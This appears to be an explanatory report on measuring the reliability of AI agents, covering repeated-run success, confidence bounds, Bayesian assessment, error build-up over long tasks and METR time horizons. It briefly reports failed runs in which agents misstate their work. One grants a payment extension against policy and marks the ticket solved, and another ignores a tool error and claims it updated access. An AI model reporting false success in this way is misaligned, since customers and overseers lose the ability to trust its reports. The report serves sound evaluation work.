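Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 66.5% on one attempt to 47.5% when it had to succeed on all 20, a far smaller drop than chance alone would produce. If it had the same independent 66.5% chance on every run of every task, the probability of 20 successes in a row would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, and it probably would not complete even one of the 507 tasks every time. It completed 241 tasks every time and never completed 106, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

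Opus 5 failed about 3,400 of its 10,140 runs. Of these failures, 2,120 (62%) were on the 106 tasks it never passed, and the rest were on 160 tasks it passed only some of the time.

The contrast is clearest between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, which have almost the same average. About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failures were on tasks it never passed. For Kimi-K3 the figure is 14%, and most of its other failures were on 408 tasks where the result changed from run to run. If staff took over every task that an agent had failed even once, GPT-6 Astra would keep 231 tasks and Kimi-K3 68.

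Suppose the retailer is comparing two refund agents that both get 4% of requests wrong, or 80 a day. The first fails every time a customer paid partly with a gift card, which happens in 4% of orders, and never fails otherwise. If a tester runs a gift-card order twenty times, the agent fails all twenty, so the problem is hard to miss. The retailer then adds a scaffold rule that sends gift-card orders to clerks, who receive 80 extra cases a day, and the agent's errors stop. An engineer can also reproduce the fault at will, which makes it easier to repair.

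The second agent fails 4% of the time on every kind of request. Its errors can't be predicted from the type of order, so clerks would have to check all 2,000 requests to find the 80 errors. Testing is also less informative, because a request with a 4% chance of failure has a 44% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, and a tester could easily mark it as safe.

One advantage of scattered failures is that a second attempt may succeed. Retrying helps if someone can tell that the first attempt failed and can undo it, as when a clerk rejects a draft reply, but not after a payment has gone to the wrong account.

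Concentrated failures are easier to manage only if the retailer can recognise the requests that cause them before the agent acts. The retailer can see a gift-card payment in the order record, but may not recognise an ambiguous complaint until the agent has misread it. Each Thinkingbox task is also a single case rather than a category, so someone has to work out what the failed cases have in common. Until the retailer acts, concentrated failures are worse for the customers they affect, because a customer with a gift card gets the wrong answer however many times they try.

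Faulty tasks may explain some of these results, but not most of them. Kimi-K3 failed every run on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least once on 75 or more of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed.

### Failures without an error message

A failed run often looks complete to someone who does not check the database. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 85%, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message and no open question. In 81%, it had also used at least one tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool result contained no explicit error either.

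In one of the failed runs, a car-insurance customer is seven days late with a $210 payment and asks for more time. The company's policy allows this customer two such arrangements in twelve months. The agent looks up the history, finds that the customer has already had two, and records this in the support ticket. Although every tool call in the run works as designed, the agent grants a third arrangement, marks the ticket as solved and thanks the customer.

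A different run did produce an error, which the agent ignored. A bank employee who could read an internal system asked for permission to change it. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access, which the agent should have removed first. The agent replied that it had updated the access, although nothing had changed.

A team that watches only error messages will measure a failure rate that is much too low. Suppose the refund agent gets 60 requests a day wrong, three times the limit, and its failures resemble those in Thinkingbox. In about 40 of them, the agent would take an action, get no error from its last tool and end normally. The team's dashboard would show at most 20 failures, so the agent would appear to be within its limit.

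Recording errors from the whole run, rather than only the last step, would reveal more failures. When Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by type, about 80% on average fell into a group in which the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. The share is this high partly because they put a run in this group whenever it fitted, even if other groups fitted too. An error is also weak evidence that a run failed, because an agent can mistype an order number, receive an error, correct the number and finish the job properly.

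The database comparison revealed mistakes that the error messages missed. Of the failed runs, 78% had a wrong value, 25% were missing a change and 43% had an extra, unintended change, with many runs having more than one of these. The retailer can make this comparison in a test because it knows what the final records should be. Nobody has prepared the correct answer for a real customer's new request, so staff would have to work it out for a sample of cases, including ones that ended without an error or a complaint.

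## How many tests a reliability claim needs

Suppose the retailer draws 299 past requests at random, runs the refund agent once on each and finds no failures. The true failure rate may well be above zero. An agent that fails on 1 request in 200 would still have about a 22% chance of handling all 299 correctly. The result supports an upper limit on the failure rate, called the confidence bound.

### What a run of clean tests supports

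The 95% confidence bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of n independent successes in a row drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. At any failure rate higher than p, n clean tests would happen less than one time in twenty, so the tester rules those rates out. A run of n clean tests therefore supports a failure rate of at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983.

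To support the limit of 1 in 100 on ordinary failures, the exact formula requires 299 tests without a failure. The limit of 1 in 100,000 on severe failures requires 299,572, which is about 150 days of the agent's entire traffic. Much smaller samples are almost useless for checking the severe limit. If the agent's true rate of severe failures were 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit, it would still have an 82% chance of handling a day's 2,000 requests without a severe failure.

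A 95% confidence bound means that fewer than 5% of agents worse than the limit would pass the test. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being within the limit. If a company tested only agents worse than the limit, a few would still pass, and none of those would be within it.

The tester can allow some failures by running a longer test. Showing that an agent fails less than 1 time in 100 takes 473 tests if one failure is allowed and 628 if two are. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures beforehand. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent that fails exactly 1 time in 100 would pass this extended test about 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Sequential tests correct for checking the results repeatedly, and they suit the monitoring of live systems.

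A short test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 1 in 200 requests has half the allowed failure rate, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 requests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets in advance both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. To give an agent with half the allowed failure rate an 80% chance of passing, the retailer needs about 2,000 tests and can allow about a dozen failures. For severe failures, the same standard takes about 2 million tests, or nearly three years of traffic.

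Comparing two agents takes more tests than checking one against a limit. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,700 tests of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails half as often as the other, when the worse one fails 1 time in 100. A retailer that has run enough tests to show its agent meets the ordinary limit may therefore have far too few to tell whether last week's update improved it.

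### Why repeated runs count for less

Instead of 299 different requests, a tester might run 15 requests 20 times each and get 300 clean runs. These runs are weaker evidence because the agent may handle a given request the same way every time, as Claude Opus 5 did on most of the Thinkingbox tasks. In that case, 19 of the 20 runs of each request add no information, and the tester has only 15 clean results. The rule of three is rough for so few results, but by the exact formula, the agent could still be failing on up to 18% of requests.

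Most agents fall somewhere between always repeating a result and varying at random. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive how much repeated runs are worth. They treat the test tasks as a random sample from a larger population and give each task its own success probability. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is:

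τ²/M + q/(MN)

Here τ² is the variance in success probability between tasks, and q is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 90% of runs on a test of 50 tasks with 20 runs each, and the variance between tasks is 0.04. A single run of a randomly chosen task has a total variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Subtracting the variance between tasks leaves 0.05 for q. The variance of the average is 0.04/50 + 0.05/1,000, or 0.00085. Its square root, the standard error, is about 2.9 percentage points.

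A tester who treated the 1,000 runs as 1,000 independent tasks would calculate a standard error of only 0.95 points and an approximate 95% range of 88% to 92%. The correct range is about 84% to 96%. More runs of the same 50 tasks would barely narrow that range, since even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 2.8 points.

The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would give the same precision. In this example it is 0.09/0.00085, or about 106, which is roughly a tenth of the number of runs. The reduction is similar in real results. Milletarì and Kundu report that Qwen3.8-27B had an average success rate of 64.0% on Thinkingbox's 98 retail tasks, with a standard error of 4.1 points. Treating the model's 1,960 runs as separate tasks would give a standard error of 1.1 points.

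Different requests can also overlap. If a tester writes 25 versions of one gift-card complaint, the agent will probably handle them alike. Kaur uses a standard correction for such clusters, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the cluster size and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of tests is 29% of the actual number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on widely used language-model tests, allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error.

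Published results do not always give enough information to make the correction. Kaur cites the safety report for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses to each, and reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. The share of responses that were harmful, which matters more directly to users, can't be calculated because the report does not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

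A tester with a fixed number of runs should therefore use most of them on new tasks. In the example above, running 500 tasks twice each would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points with the same 1,000 runs. Measuring pass^k still requires running some tasks many times.

The usual formulas for a margin of error are also unreliable for small tests, because they assume a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with clustered questions in which only one of the methods compared, which modelled the clusters explicitly, gave ranges with the right coverage at every sample size. The usual formula is at its worst when the agent makes no mistakes, because it then gives a standard error of zero. In that case the tester should use the clean-run bound and count requests rather than runs.

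### The mix of requests behind a figure

Even a large test supports a claim only about the mix of requests in it. Suppose the retailer tests the refund agent once on each of 4,000 different requests, and 5% of them are lost-parcel claims, as in normal traffic.

| Kind of request | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple returns | 3,800 | 19 | 0.5% |
| Lost-parcel claims | 200 | 20 | 10% |
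| All requests | 4,000 | 39 | 0.98% |

The upper confidence bound is about 1.2%, so the tests do not yet show that the agent meets the ordinary limit, although its observed rate is just inside it. In the bad month described earlier, 15% of requests are lost-parcel claims. Reweighting the same results for that month gives a rate of about 1.9% and doubles the bound to about 2.5%. The gap between the estimate and the bound grows from about a quarter of a percentage point to more than half a point, because more of the estimate now depends on only 200 tests.

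The retailer can prepare for this by giving rare kinds of request a larger share of the tests than they have in normal use, then reweighting the results to match the actual mix. If it split the 4,000 tests evenly between the two kinds, the estimate for the normal mix would be almost as precise as before, and the margin of error for the bad month would be half as wide.

The mix of requests also affects what a test with no failures can show. A random sample of 299 requests would include about 15 lost-parcel claims. If the agent handled all 299 correctly, it could still be failing on 18% of lost-parcel claims. Those failures would make the overall failure rate about 0.9% in the normal mix, which is within the limit, but 2.7% in the bad month.

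Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show with real models how the mix of questions can change accuracy. GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55% of questions in school reading exercises. If the school exercises made up 10% of a mix of the two, it would be right about 87% of the time, and if they made up 90%, about 59%. The same change would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy only from about 89% to 85%. The 55% figure is somewhat uncertain, because two models outscore GPT-4o on the school exercises in the paper's results table, but the paper ranks GPT-4o above them elsewhere.

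*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that organisations often already have a collection of tests that does not match the real mix of use. Reweighting can correct the proportions, but only for kinds of request that the collection contains. Kaur points out more generally that a test with no failures places no limit on the live failure rate without some assumption about how the test resembles live use. If the refund agent's tests include no requests in Portuguese, the agent could fail on every Portuguese request in live use without affecting the test result.

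### Where testing alone runs out

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems. They considered this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But they concluded that no existing method could show that complex software met such a requirement.

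Part of their argument is that debugging brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures was 289 units after 6,380 units of running time, and 1,054 units after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain can cause failures extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

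Each repair also weakens the earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. If the retailer's staff fix a severe failure on day 100 of a 150-day test, the first 100 days tested a different version of the agent.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, calculates how long such tests would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli argue that building the system from several programs that vote would not avoid the problem, because no practical experiment could show that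 the programs fail independently at such low rates.

Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports the study's finding that testers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, in a test where some deaths occur, would take about 5 billion miles.

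The refund agent's severe limit is much less demanding than these, and its requests arrive only about every 43 seconds. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real use. In their example, where each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives an input a month would need only 16 days. The retailer can also shorten testing by running many simulated requests at once. If each takes five minutes, 100 copies of the agent could finish 299,572 requests in ten or eleven days.

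Obtaining that many different, realistic requests and judging the results is harder. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The test needs about 590 times as many requests as Thinkingbox has tasks, and each request needs a correct final record. At two minutes a case, staff would need about 10,000 hours to check the results by hand.

The retailer could reduce this work by replaying past requests and checking only those where the agent and the clerk decided differently. If clerks make ordinary errors on 1.5% of requests and the agent on 1%, the retailer would have about 7,500 cases to review. This method misses any request that both got wrong in the same way. It also needs a simulated customer whenever the agent asks a question that the clerk didn't ask.

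### What evidence from outside the test can add

Bayesian methods include what the retailer knows about the agent before the test, which the clean-run calculation leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate seems beforehand, and updates it with the results. This gives the probability that the agent meets the limit, which the classical confidence bound does not give.

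However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution. Assessors often choose one for mathematical convenience, and when the tests contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that choice. Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only one or two limited statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than this". The method then uses whichever prior distribution fits those statements and gives the least favourable answer.

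Suppose the retailer has good reason to be 90% confident that the refund agent's rate of severe failures is at most 1 in 10 million. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is just above the limit of 1 in 100,000. The odds that the agent meets the limit then start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so clean tests have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each clean request multiplies them by about 1.0000099, so the retailer needs about 75,500 clean requests, or 38 days of traffic instead of 150.

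With a weak prior belief, the method can require more testing than the classical calculation. If the retailer starts only 10% confident, the odds begin at 1 to 9, and it needs about 519,000 clean requests, or 260 days. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. They assumed the cars were designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars met this goal, 69 million clean miles would be enough to show they were as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million in the RAND study. With 10% prior confidence, it would take 476 million.

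The saving is therefore only as sound as the reasons for the 90%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learning software, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the refund agent, this might be a rule in ordinary code that blocks payment to any account except the one that paid for the order. Engineers can inspect and test such a rule thoroughly, so it could justify the 90%, whereas a manager's good impression of the agent would not.

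Zhao and colleagues show that no single prior distribution is the most cautious for every question. The prior that gives the worst average failure rate differs from the one that gives the lowest confidence that the rate is below a limit, so an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still get a result that is too optimistic by using one prior to answer the other question. Failures during testing also remove the advantage of a strong prior. With 43 deaths on the road, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles for a claim that takes 5 billion by the RAND method, even with 90% prior confidence.

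The same paper extends the method to new versions of a system. Suppose the refund agent has completed its 75,500 clean requests when the provider releases a new model. If the retailer is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 20,600 more clean requests, or ten days. If it is only 80% confident, it needs about 193,000 more, or 96 days, which is longer than the original test. Under this method, the initial 90% confidence in the old version does not automatically carry over to the new one. A product that changes every few weeks would change again before a 96-day test finished.

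Deliberate attempts to cause a failure can provide more evidence per test than a random sample of requests. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, describes a hypothetical attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If standard prompts caused harm once in 1,000 tries on an unsafe system and once in 2,000 on an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 tries without harm to lower the odds as much.

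To use this approach, the retailer has to measure how often the attack succeeds against agents it knows are faulty, such as one it has altered to skip the account check. It must also count a series of connected attempts by one tester as a single test. The result helps the retailer decide whether the agent has a particular weakness, but does not show how often ordinary customers would trigger it.

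Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a method called HIP-LLM that carries uncertainty about both prior beliefs and usage into the final result. It arranges tasks in levels, such as Python programming within programming in general, so that evidence about one kind of task helps estimate reliability on related kinds. The assessor states prior beliefs as ranges. For example, an assessor might expect a success rate of 80% to 90% and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 past observations. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation across these ranges and reports the lowest and highest results.

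A simplified version with one kind of request shows how the ranges work. If the refund agent succeeds on 18 of 20 lost-parcel claims, those beliefs give estimated success rates from about 82% to 90%, because the prior matters a great deal with so few tests. If it succeeds on 1,800 of 2,000, the range narrows to between 89.5% and 90%, so two assessors who started with different beliefs would nearly agree.

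The method then weights each kind of task by its share of real use. The weights can be fixed numbers or, if the assessor is unsure about future use, probability distributions. In simulations where Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues knew the true reliability, weighting by the size of each test set, as many benchmark averages do, gave larger errors than weighting by true usage.

HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance that the next several tasks will all succeed, which is often what an owner wants to know. In the simplest Bayesian model, where every failure rate is equally plausible before testing, the chance of m more successes after n tests without a failure is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m). After 150 days without a severe failure, the refund agent would have only about a 50% chance of going another 150 days without one.

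HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts afresh and does not affect the next, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose results depend on one another through memory or tools. The refund agent might qualify if every case starts with an empty conversation, but not if a mistake in the order database affects later cases. They demonstrated the method on question sets where the models succeeded between 42% and 91% of the time. This does not show how well it would work for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, where the prior would have far more influence.

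### From a tolerated rate to days of traffic

The table shows how many failure-free tests are needed for 95% confidence, with no prior evidence, and how long the refund agent would take to receive that many requests. The tests must use different requests in a representative mix, with one unchanged version of the agent and a check that detects every failure. The last column is a judgement for a retailer of this size.

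| Tolerated failure rate | Clean tests needed | Refund-agent traffic | Is testing alone practical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (ordinary limit) | 299 | 0.15 days | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 days | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15 days | Yes, if software checks most results |
| 1 in 100,000 (severe limit) | 299,572 | 150 days | **Barely: testing alone stops being practical here** |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1,498 days (4.1 years) | No |
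| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 41 years | No |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 410 years | No |

A company that handles more requests can test for lower failure rates. With 200,000 requests a day, it would receive 3 million in 15 days, which could in principle support a limit of one severe failure per million requests. But if it gathered that evidence from live requests, any failures would affect customers, and an agent exactly at that limit would cause about three severe failures during the test.

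## How errors build up over long tasks

So far, this report has counted each request as a single pass or fail. But the refund agent handles a request in a series of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result.

In the simplest model, every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task. The agent completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. If it gets 99% of steps right, it completes about 49% of 70-step tasks. To complete 99% of 50-step tasks, it would have to get 99.98% of steps right, which is about one error in 5,000 steps.

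| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |

If a typical refund takes ten steps, the limit of 1 ordinary failure in 100 requests allows an ordinary error in about 1 step in 1,000, and the limit on severe failures allows a severe error in 1 step in a million.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

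The refund agent fails on 1 simple return in 200 and 1 lost-parcel claim in 10. The steps in a lost-parcel claim are probably harder, for instance because the courier's records contradict the customer. If length were the only difference, a lost-parcel claim would need about 21 times as many steps as a simple return.

When difficulty varies between tasks, the average error rate per step can make an agent seem less likely to finish long tasks than it is. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes about 62% of 70-step tasks, compared with 49% in the simple model, which applies the 1% rate to every step. At 700 steps, the simple model predicts about one success in 1,100 tasks, while this agent would still complete half.

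The same step can also become harder because the task around it is longer. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next calculation. In the first experiment, a small language model called Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps, eight times each, and 48-step versions that began with the same 24 steps, also eight times each. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when 24 more steps followed. Under the simple model, 87% success on 24 steps would mean about 76% on 48. The published results imply that Qwen3-8B got all 48 steps right in at most 22% of runs.

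Most of the drop on the shared steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the chain grew to 96. When Ruiqi Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This supports dividing a long job at points where a person or a program can check the intermediate result. But these were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a customer-service agent.

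Agents also correct some of their errors, which the simple model leaves out. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage, and its chance of completing 70 steps successfully rises from 49% to 93%. The benefit depends on whether the agent can see its errors. A mistyped order number usually produces an error message, but the car-insurance agent on Thinkingbox received none when it granted a third payment extension.

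Some early errors make all the later work worthless. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order in 5% of cases, then performs each of the remaining 49 steps correctly 99.99% of the time. It gets about 99.9% of its steps right but completes only 94.5% of cases, and making the later steps perfect would raise that only to 95%. If the task grew to 500 steps, the agent would still complete about 90% of cases, while the simple model, using the average error rate from the 50-step task, predicts 58%.

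An agent's success rate per step therefore cannot show how it will do on longer tasks, and a prediction based on that rate can be too high or too low. The alternative is to test agents on whole tasks of many lengths.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements of this kind are the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability. It describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

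METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. Its 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

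The agent then attempts every task several times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls. A 2026 research note from METR gives the horizon for any success probability p:

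horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The curve's 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), and its 99% horizon is h divided by 99^(1/β). An agent's 50% and 80% horizons therefore determine β, which gives the curve's prediction for the 99% horizon.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 the best agents had nearly reached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact figure literally.

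*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's results from a new suite, which includes much longer tasks than before and some that a program cannot score. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year at that pace. METR's headline figures have been for a 50% success rate, so "can finish" probably means success about half the time. The figures for how long the new tasks take people are mostly estimates.

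Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design tests of AI systems that its own researchers could use, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at the design task, though. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But the suite has too few judgement tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

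Refund work includes both kinds of task. A reviewer can check whether a simple return meets the deadline, but may not be able to check whether a vague complaint deserves a goodwill payment.

### From 50% to 99%

The retailer needs the refund agent to succeed on at least 99% of requests, but METR reports horizons only at 50% and 80%, so the 99% horizon has to be estimated. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*. On the logistic curve, the ratio of the two, 5.48, equals 4^(1/β). This makes β about 0.81 and the 99% horizon about 30 seconds.

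In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Fitted to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes. But it also gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, far above the measured 25.

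Later analysts fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the failure rate per minute fall or rise with task length; a value of 1 means a constant rate. Ruiqi Zhao cites Hamilton's fits, which put the parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Zhao also reports that Ord gave up the original hypothesis in 2026 and wrote that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate". GPT-5's two horizons imply a value of about 0.67.

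| Curve for GPT-5 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, fitted at 50% | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Constant failure rate, fitted at 80% | 78 minutes | 25 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Logistic, fitted at both | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Weibull, fitted at both | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 14 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves both match the two measurements exactly, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. All four give a 99% horizon of 2 minutes or less for an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of more than two hours.

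Opus 4.6 shows how fragile such figures are. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon a little over an hour. If we take the 80% horizon as 70 minutes, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. That is shorter than GPT-5's, even though Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was five times as long. A few failures on very easy tasks account for much of this. In one check, METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. The curve could now be steeper, so the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Those figures give a 99% horizon of nearly 4 minutes, more than ten times the earlier estimate.

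Calculating GPT-6 Astra's 99% horizon requires an assumption about how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If its 50% horizon is 40 hours and its success rate falls as GPT-5's did, its 99% horizon is about 8.5 minutes. If its 50% horizon is the same but its success rate falls as Opus 4.6's did, its 99% horizon is about 1 minute.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks. By the clean-run formula, an agent would have to complete 299 different tasks of about the same length without a failure to support a 99% success rate at that length, and METR's whole suite has only 228. Most of the new tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. The result would also depend heavily on the method of analysis and on any broken tasks. If 1 task in 100 were impossible because of a scoring mistake, a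 perfect agent would appear to succeed only 99% of the time.

METR nevertheless expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about growth, although researchers disagree about whether reliability keeps pace with capability. But when the horizon reaches a given length also depends on its starting level, which can't be inferred from the growth rate. If horizons grow tenfold a year, one that starts at 14 seconds reaches ten minutes about eleven months later than one that starts at 2 minutes.

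### Even odds on a task, or half of the tasks

A 50% horizon could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. METR reports a result between the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

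Claude Opus 5's failures on Thinkingbox were concentrated in the same way. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, cited by Ruiqi Zhao, estimates the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. That length is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which is based on a single attempt. If every task of a given length were equally hard for the agent, GPT-5's curve would imply a length almost eight times shorter than the ordinary horizon.

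A task near an agent's horizon may well be one that the agent always completes. An organisation can't tell from the horizon alone which third the task belongs to, but running the task a few dozen times would either make it likely that the agent always completes it or rule that out.

### What the reanalyses leave standing

Several researchers reworked METR's data in 2026, and the growth rate held up best. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this possible bias remains untested. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth either.

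The horizons are much less certain. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two professionals would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the professionals' failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Other curves that METR tried fit about as well, but lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks matters even more. Removing the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

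The choice of curve matters least near the middle, where most of the evidence lies. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential and logistic curves ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The curves diverge at a 99% success rate, where there are almost no data to constrain them.

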